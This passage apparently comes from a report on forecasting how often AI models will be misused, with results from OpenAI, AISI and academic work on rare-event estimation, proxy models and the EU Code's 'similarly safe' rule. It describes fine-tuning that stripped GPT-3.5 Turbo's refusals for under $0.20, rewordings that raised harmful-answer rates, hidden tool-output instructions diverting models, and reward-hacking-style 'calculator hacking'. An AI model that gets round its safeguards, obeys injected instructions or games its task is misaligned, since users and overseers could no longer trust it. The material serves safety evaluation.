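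This conclusion also assumes that the audit detects every new type of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more. If it misses a third of them, a new type well above the threshold has a one in three chance of going undetected. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking. But calculator hacking was the most frequent misbehaviour in any of the releases studied, so catching it is weak evidence that the audit would find ten cases in 700,000. A developer could test the audit further by removing known categories from the list one at a time and checking whether the audit finds them again.

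Before release, the same rule gives a higher limit, about 10 per 100,000, because the simulations contain only 200,000 replies. A new harm as common as extremism or self-harm would fall below that limit, since neither category reached 6 per 100,000 for any of the four models. The audit looked only for misalignment, so the study sets no such limit for new kinds of misuse.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

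OpenAI could not fairly check its April 2026 forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation pipeline. A developer that changes only its simulator can still compare the old forecast with a new count, but a fair comparison becomes difficult if it also changes how it selects or grades conversations. It could avoid this problem by applying the old grader and selection rules to a sample of the new model's traffic. OpenAI said it would prioritise being able to validate its estimates in future cards.

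OpenAI had a fairly short period in which to test its July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it gave ChatGPT users an updated version of the model on 6 August, four weeks after publishing the forecast. A test window of 7 to 21 days would have closed on 30 July, before the two versions could be mixed. OpenAI did not report how the forecast turned out in the model-safety section of its September card for GPT-6 Astra.

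Safeguards outside the model can also spoil a check. The July forecast was for rates in the model's own replies, but in August OpenAI described an additional outside safeguard that is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. To check the predicted rise in sexual content, OpenAI would have to count replies before that safeguard acts.

If a developer withholds a model, there is no public traffic to compare with the forecast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding models can also bias the sample of forecasts that developers do check. Suppose every model has a true rate of 20 per 100,000, and half the forecasts are too low by a factor of 1.5 (about 13) while half are too high by the same factor (30). If the developer releases only models with forecasts below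 20, every checked forecast will be too low, even though the method has no overall bias.

If a forecast of misuse leads the developer to retrain the model before release, the forecast can't be checked fairly, because the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. The developer can make a new forecast for the retrained model and check that instead. It could also save the original model and run it on the traffic that arrives after release. This would test whether the change in traffic would have made the first forecast wrong, but it would not reveal faults in the simulation.

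OpenAI ran all the forecast checks described here. Outsiders can inspect the public registration to see what the researchers predicted and when. The experiment with public WildChat conversations comes closest to an outside replication, but Williams and colleagues ran that too, and judged the results against OpenAI's private counts. Other researchers could repeat it using the published rates if they had access to the same models and gave the graders the same instructions. To verify those rates, an auditor would need to draw and grade its own sample of OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour, which would also show whether the results hold outside ChatGPT.

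## Can misuse too rare to show up in testing be forecast?

A developer can't count failures that never appear in its sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of 1 million conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

Williams and colleagues give a failure this rare as an example of what deployment simulation is likely to miss. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that the model is safe. If a sample of N replies contains no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/N, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain none. For 1 million replies, that is about 1 in 333,000, thirty times the rate in this example. The developer would need 100 million replies to see about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third.

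Failures too rare to show up in testing can still happen every day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one in 10 million of those messages got a dangerous answer, ChatGPT would give about 250 dangerous answers a day.

This limit matters most for the gravest misuse, because even one set of working instructions for a weapon could do great harm. Insults do most of their damage through repetition, so a kind of insult too rare to sample probably matters little. Few people ask for weapon instructions, and developers train their models to refuse, so even a large sample may contain no harmful answers. None of the twenty categories in the GPT-5 study separately covers chemical or biological weapons, and a good forecast for "violent wrongdoing" in general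 is little evidence about misuse involving those weapons.

A harmful answer can be rare because few people send the prompts that produce it, or because those prompts produce it only occasionally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats rare inputs and rare outputs as complementary research problems, and a developer has to deal with both. The methods below start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it is harmful.

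### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast how a model will respond to a much larger set. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer draws test prompts at random from the same source as the future prompts and estimates the elicitation probability p of each. This is more informative than a single reply per prompt. Two prompts may both have produced only refusals so far, even though one is a thousand times more likely than the other to produce a harmful answer.
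2. It converts each probability to a score, using natural logarithms: score = −log(−log p). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in a hundred becomes −1.53, and one half becomes 0.37. Scores have no upper limit, so extending a line through them can never give a probability above 1.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them: log(share of prompts scoring at least this high) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
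4. It extends the line. The highest score among n prompts should be close to the score that one prompt in n reaches, so the developer sets the share to 1/n, solves for the score and converts it back to a probability.

The line in step 3 is straight because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues support using the Gumbel distribution by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy is an intuition rather than a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

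Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million for the prompt at the top 1% and 1 in a million for the prompt at the top 0.1%. In powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Because of the way the score is defined, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The next exponents are therefore 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5:

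| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.34 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.05 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.76 | about 1 in 340 |

If the developer had sampled each of the 1,000 prompts once, it would probably have seen no harmful reply. But it can forecast that, among a million prompts, one will draw a harmful reply about once in every 340 attempts.

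The last column gives the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. This approximates how well the most effective prompt would work for someone who found it and kept using it. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of the n prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million but the aggregate risk is 63%. In the example above, the two are closer because a few prompts account for most of the risk. For 100,000 prompts, the worst-query risk is about 0.04%, and summing the probabilities along the line gives an aggregate risk of roughly 0.17%.

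### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers removed any that contained the key term of the answer. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

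Sampling thousands of replies to every prompt would have taken too much compute. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing a key fact, which required only a single run of the model. This misses every other way of stating the fact, so it understates the chance of a useful answer.

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores from between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. They compared it with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale to factors. "Behaviour frequency" is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

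| Measure | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | about 47× | about 235× |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | about 6× | about 4,500× |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts, average error | about 19× | about 330× |

The log-normal forecast did worse because it relies mostly on ordinary prompts, which reveal little about the most dangerous ones. It also underestimated more than twice as often, and underestimating is the more dangerous error.

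If the average error of 47× covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer making a single forecast would not know whether it was one of these. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error nearly fivefold. But the line always depends on only ten of the prompts, so a different random draw could change it considerably.

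The researchers also ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any reply that contained the key term. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by about 1.5× on average, compared with about 3× for assuming that the worst test prompt would remain the worst. When no test prompt worked more than half the time but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

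This was an easier problem, though, because the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts and elicitation probabilities had to be fairly high to show up in a few hundred replies. The result supports using the method to predict when an occasional failure will become reliable, but it is weaker evidence about failures that occur once in a million replies.

### Estimating a small probability for one prompt

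To use this method, a developer needs elicitation probabilities, and small ones are expensive to measure. An answer that appears once in 10,000 replies takes around 100,000 replies to measure well. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with *importance sampling*. They sample replies from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, then correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts as

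weight = probability of that reply from the target model ÷ probability of it from the altered copy

and each harmless reply counts as zero. The average over all replies is the estimate.

Suppose the altered copy answers a prompt harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely to come from the target model. The target model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies would contain about 100 harmful ones if it came from the copy, but probably none if it came from the target model.

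The estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the copy rarely gives the kind of harmful answer the target model tends to give. Most samples then miss those answers, and the occasional sample that includes one gets a very large weight. The researchers therefore kept the copy close to the target model, for example by blending the two models' predictions for each word.

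The researchers tried the method on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models, and first showed why it is needed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it answered 74% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

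Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 replies agreed with plain-sampling estimates from 10,000 replies.

But the plain samples can't confirm the smallest estimates. When 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain only one harmful reply on average. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies. Some of the published estimates are below 1 in 100 billion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling.

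Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get harmful answers. One question about spreading hostility to foreigners had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, while its most effective rewording had an estimated chance of 28%. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such gaps, but plain sampling also showed a large effect. When the same model replied 100 times to each of 100 requests, 11% of the requests got at least one harmful answer with the original wording, and 61% did with the worst rewording.

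Rather than rely on one wording, a developer could estimate the probability for many prompts and use the results to predict what will happen with new ones. If F is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the tested prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The researchers used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings as a test set to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. They report that the predictions were reliable.

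This is an easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request ended up in the second group is about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every "unseen" prompt had a rewording in the test set. The result therefore shows only that the method can handle new wordings of requests it has already seen. Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, the formula also cannot predict a probability higher than any in the test set. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Jones and colleagues' method in place of the fixed sentences, but they didn't test this.

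Newer methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to build the altered copy, and that such examples can themselves be rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the copy with a signal that indicates progress towards the event before it has occurred. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as a particular word fragment appearing, they report that their method is on average more than 800× as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is included. On the smaller model, the error for such events was within about 16× on average in 95% of repeated estimates.

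These results could be checked because the tests used events whose true probabilities could be established independently, down to 1 in a billion. But the two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were appearances of word fragments, which are much easier to define than dangerous answers.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, not from the altered copy. They generate many replies at once, pausing at intervals to copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. They adjust each reply's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average. Because every reply comes from the original model, a developer can reuse the same replies if it later changes its definition of a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues describe the study of rare events in language models as at an early stage.

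### What these methods assume

When a judge decides which replies are harmful, its false alarms limit how small a probability the developer can measure. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless replies, a prompt that never produces a harmful reply will still appear to produce one about every 100,000 replies.

The methods also require access to the target model. Angell and colleagues' form of importance sampling requires the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which outside auditors usually can't get. An auditor who can only send prompts could still use Jones and colleagues' method by sampling many replies to each prompt, but this would take much more computation. Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering, though they explain how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations.

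These methods do not predict one model's behavior from another's. Jones and colleagues' line describes how one model responds to one source of prompts. A developer who fitted it to an older model could forecast that model's response to a million prompts, but would have to assume that the new model has the same line to apply the forecast to it. The previous-rate forecast relies on the same assumption, which is riskier for rare failures because models can differ so much in how they respond to the same prompt. For the question about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1 in 5,000 for Qwen2.5-7B but about 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B. These models come from different companies, and successive versions of one model may be more alike.

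Even the ranking of two models can change with the number of replies sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the 313 requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers sampled few replies per request, but to more after about 1,000. So a developer can't assume that the model that does better on an ordinary test will also have fewer rare failures.

Making a model safer doesn't necessarily make its worst failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if safety training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the extreme tail doesn't change, so an extreme-value forecast may still be too low. The paper proposes training models specifically to make their worst cases more predictable.

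The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same pool of machine-written prompts, so they did not test what happens when the source changes. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but checking that directly would cost too much.

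This assumption fails when attackers adapt after a refusal, and adapting may help them substantially. In the rewording experiment, even rewordings that weren't designed to be more effective sometimes raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude.

One alternative is to search deliberately for prompts that make the model fail. Like other tests on hard prompts, this doesn't measure how often the model would fail in use. Jones and colleagues note that a search may also find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because it covers the wrong prompts.

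### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Extreme-value forecasts and importance sampling would be more useful for predicting real misuse if the prompts came from real users. Replayed traffic supplies such prompts, but almost all are harmless, so the developer can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the traffic into groups, or strata, and heavily oversampling the risky one. The developer then weights each group's harmful rate by the group's true share of the traffic, as in post-stratification.

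Suppose a developer has 100 million old messages, and a classifier marks 0.1% of them, or 100,000, as risky. The new model gives harmful replies to one in 10,000 of the risky messages and to none of the rest, so its overall failure rate is one in 10 million. A random sample of 1 million messages would probably contain no failures. If the developer replays all the risky messages, it can expect about 10 harmful replies, using a tenth as much computation. Multiplying the share of messages marked risky by the failure rate among them gives 0.001 × (10 ÷ 100,000), or one in 10 million, which matches the true overall rate.

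*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which recommends the technique for measuring how much rule-breaking content a platform misses, explains that with a poor classifier, people must review more content to get an equally precise estimate, but the estimate is still correct on average. This is because the classifier only affects which content people review, and people judge whether it breaks the rules.

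For very rare failures, however, an estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in any one test. Suppose the classifier in the example catches only half of the failures, so the true rate is two in 10 million. The developer replays the 100,000 risky messages and 900,000 of the others. About 91% of the time, it finds no failure among the others and estimates a rate of one in 10 million, half the true rate. The rest of the time it finds one or more, and a single one raises the estimate to about 12 in 10 million, six times the true rate.

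Even if those 900,000 messages produced no failures, messages like them could still contribute as much as 1 in 300,000 to the overall rate, more than thirty times the risky group's contribution of 1 in 10 million. Stratified sampling therefore greatly reduces the work of measuring failures that the classifier can predict, but it hardly reduces the uncertainty about the rest.

Online platforms already have a method of this kind. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes choosing content for review each day partly by a risk score, then dividing each item's result by its chance of selection to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. According to the paper, if a few items have much higher scores than the others, the estimate can be as imprecise as one from a much smaller sample.

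A platform can directly score the content it wants to judge, but a developer replaying old conversations has to score the user's messages before the new model has replied. The new model may fail on messages that looked harmless with the old one. Williams and colleagues mention stratified sampling only as an option for future versions of deployment simulation, and no published study appears to have tried it on replayed traffic.

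In principle, a developer could combine all these methods. It could select risky conversations from old traffic, estimate the new model's elicitation probability for each by importance sampling, and use Jones and colleagues' line to extend the results to more prompts. With 500 replies to each of 1,000 conversations, this would take half a million replies, not counting the work of building the altered copy. For the gravest misuse, the obstacle would then be finding the conversations. If people seek help with a particular weapon once in 50 million messages, the 100 million messages in the example would contain about two such requests, too few to fit any line.

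## When can another model stand in for the unreleased one?

If requests for help with a weapon are too rare to appear in earlier models' traffic, a developer has to test directly what the new model can do and whether it refuses. Because these tests need experts, computing time and often outside laboratories, and developers release many versions of each model, they test one version thoroughly and apply the results to others.

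How well this works depends on whether they carry over a model's ability to do something dangerous or its willingness to do it.

### The same model with more computing time

GPT-5.5 Pro differs from GPT-5.5 only in using more computation while answering. On a set of biochemistry problems, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. The extra computation raised the score about five times as much as the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further only if the score jumped by 30%.

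Another test covers the unwritten know-how needed at each stage of making a biological weapon. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. The test has 60 questions, so Pro exceeded the experts' score by only one answer, but a developer who relied on GPT-5.5's score would have placed Pro below the experts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that computing time affects performance in cyber attacks too. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt when limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit. AISI expects performance in longer simulated attacks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

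There is less evidence on refusals. OpenAI's table of results on challenging prompts lists GPT-5.5 but not Pro. Extra computation doesn't obviously make a model more willing to help with something harmful, so GPT-5.5's refusal rate is a reasonable guess for Pro's. GPT-5.5's ability scores are better treated as a minimum for Pro's.

### Siblings in one family

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol together with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Luna was the fastest and cheapest of the three. OpenAI simulated deployment only for Sol, so it published no forecast of misuse rates for Terra or Luna.

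OpenAI did test all three on biology prompts, without its outside filters. The failure rates below follow from its published scores. "Dual-use" prompts ask for knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Model | Unsafe replies, severe prompts | Unsafe replies, dual-use prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
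| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.1% |

The siblings' rates of unsafe replies differ by at most a factor of 1.2. These rates changed by as much as a factor of 2.6 from one generation to the next, and the rate of needless refusals once fell by a factor of more than 7. On this subject, at least, Terra or Luna would have been a better proxy for Sol's refusals than GPT-5.5.

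OpenAI also tested whether hostile instructions hidden in the output of search and other tools could divert the models from their task. The three sibling models differed more on this test. Sol failed to resist in 9.0% of cases, Terra in 5.4% and Luna in 10.3%.

They differ more in ability. OpenAI tests cyber skill with 63 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the two smaller models are closer in cyber skill to earlier flagships than to Sol.

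OpenAI used this ranking to justify running one test only on Sol. It had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI concluded that Sol is below "Critical", the top level of its risk framework. It concluded the same about Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on easier tests.

This reasoning is sound as long as the ranking holds for the skill in question. If a strong model can't do something, a weaker sibling probably can't either, but a weak model's failure is little evidence about a stronger one. The ranking doesn't always hold. On the weapons know-how test, Terra scored highest of the three, at 84.1%. However, the score counts refusals as correct, and OpenAI suspects the test has become too easy to separate its best models, so Terra's lead may not reflect a real advantage.

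There is no similar shortcut for willingness, because a less able model may be just as compliant or more so. The three models also have different protections. Sol and Terra have a new monitor that reads the model's internal activity and can pause a reply before the user sees it, but Luna doesn't. Even if all three models produced harmful replies equally often, users might receive more of them from Luna.

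### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and compression

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may get an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy saved during training. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, two weeks before the release. The released model differed slightly from both, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on it.

A newer checkpoint of the same model can be noticeably more capable. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. That checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that large gains don't always require a new model release.

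The change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished 9 of 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get at least 6 of the 9 about 18% of the time. The second simulation adds evidence that the improvement is real.

GPT-5.5's results on the 32-step attack show how uncertain estimates from such small samples are. OpenAI reported 1 success in 10 attempts in April, AISI reported 3 in May, and OpenAI reported 2 in July. Chance alone could explain the spread. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time.

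*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can easily change a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. A customised model can therefore be much more compliant with harmful requests than the original, even if whoever customised it didn't intend this.

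Mild compression is less of a problem. *Quantisation* stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that models quantised to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, but that 3 bits made them significantly worse. Removing half the weights also did substantial damage. Both studies used models that are now old, so they show what can go wrong but not how much today's models would change.

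Evaluators sometimes want a version of a model that refuses less. OpenAI gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one such version of GPT-5.5 and another that was representative of the launch model. CAISI mostly used the representative version in its cyber tests, switching to the other when the model refused. The version that refuses less is a good proxy for what GPT-5.5 can do, but not for how often it complies with requests.

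### From one generation to the next

Earlier generations are the weakest proxies for an unreleased model's refusals. In OpenAI's April 2026 comparison, GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5% of the challenging extremism prompts, while the three earlier models failed on none.

How much ability changes between generations depends heavily on the test. The table compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several tasks. Irregular is a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills.

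| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step network attack, attempts finished | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Irregular's search for new flaws in current products, challenges solved | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, average success | about 25% | 28% |
| Irregular's short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 92% | 91% |
| Predicting which modified virus shells assemble properly, rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.529 |

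The success rate roughly doubled or tripled in the first two rows. The short tasks couldn't show much improvement because GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum on them. A developer who looked only at the last three rows would therefore have treated GPT-5.5 as an excellent proxy.

Scores on a single test can also change unevenly from one model to the next. On Irregular's long scenarios, average success jumped from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5, then nearly levelled off.

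Some abilities change little from one model generation to the next. CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's biological abilities relevant to national security. GPT-5 was therefore a fair proxy for GPT-5.5 in CAISI's biology tests, although GPT-5.4 was a poor proxy for it in several cyber tests.

### Extrapolating from a series of models

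Rather than assume that a new model will match an old one, a developer can fit a trend to several models and extend it. The best-known trends of this kind are *scaling laws*, regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources spent on it. The developer trains several small models, fits a curve such as

error = a + b × computation^(−c)

and reads off the error expected from a much larger model. Here a is the error that no amount of computation removes, and b and c come from the small models. If c is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the remaining avoidable error.

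Such curves usually describe how well a model predicts text. They don't directly give its chance of breaking into a network, let alone of refusing to try, so a developer who wants to forecast a dangerous skill needs a measure of that skill.

AISI measures cyber skill with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

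Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the most capable models at each date:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

In November 2025 the estimated doubling time was 8 months, which would take a 16-minute time horizon to about 45 minutes in a year. By February 2026 new evidence had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which would take the same horizon to about 94 minutes, roughly double the earlier forecast.

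AISI left out each model in turn to check whether the newer estimate depended on any one of them, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even so, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend substantially. This kind of check shows whether a curve describes past models consistently, but it can't detect a change of pace that starts with the next model.

AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a one-off jump or a faster trend. Its tests can hardly settle this, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest of them takes an expert 12 hours. Software engineering data from METR, a research non-profit, provide some support for fast growth. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from these data, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

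### How steady progress can cause a sudden jump in risk

Even a correct trend in ability can give a poor forecast of misuse, because many attacks are useful to the attacker only if every step succeeds. If an attack takes 32 steps and a model has the same chance s of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole attack is s³². The table shows how this chance changes as the failure rate per step keeps halving.

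| Failure rate per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

Each row represents the same proportional improvement. The first halving makes the attack about forty times more likely to succeed, but the attack still almost always fails. After two more halvings, it succeeds almost half the time.

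The results of AISI's network attack simulation had a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the later Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who can't attack a network alone gains little from a model that gets halfway, so a misuse rate measured with Opus 4.6 might have badly underestimated demand for Mythos Preview.

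Real steps aren't equally hard, and a single step that a model can't do will stop it every time. In a different AISI simulation with stronger defences, GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished. Counting steps gives a developer earlier warning of what the next model might do than counting only completed attacks, which would be zero here.

Completing AISI's simulation is also much easier than causing real damage, because the simulated networks are small and undefended and the attacker starts inside them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test threshold as a threshold for harm. It is weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards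 and attackers need time to adapt.

### The EU rule on similarly safe models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a rule for when one model may stand in for another. The chapter is a part of the voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers *systemic risks*, which include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with large-scale cyber attacks. Developers apply the rule to each risk separately, so a model might qualify as a stand-in for one risk but not another.

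The developer first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, which oversees the rules, must also have received the report. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, this condition counts as met if the developer built the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

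A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of both general ability and ability relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
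- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such a rise.

The developer has to include a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the model qualifies, several duties fall away:

| Usual duty | Relief for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model for the risk | No outside evaluation needed for that risk |
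| Give outside evaluators free access after release | No such access needed for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | No six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | No summary needed |

The developer still has to identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

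### Would the rule catch the differences?

GPT-5.5 Pro scores seven points higher than GPT-5.5 in biochemistry, so the benchmark condition would probably prevent a developer from treating Pro as equivalent to GPT-5.5 for biological risk. The condition has this effect only if the developer runs the benchmark on Pro itself. The Code supports testing Pro separately, because it defines a "model" as a single version for these comparisons.

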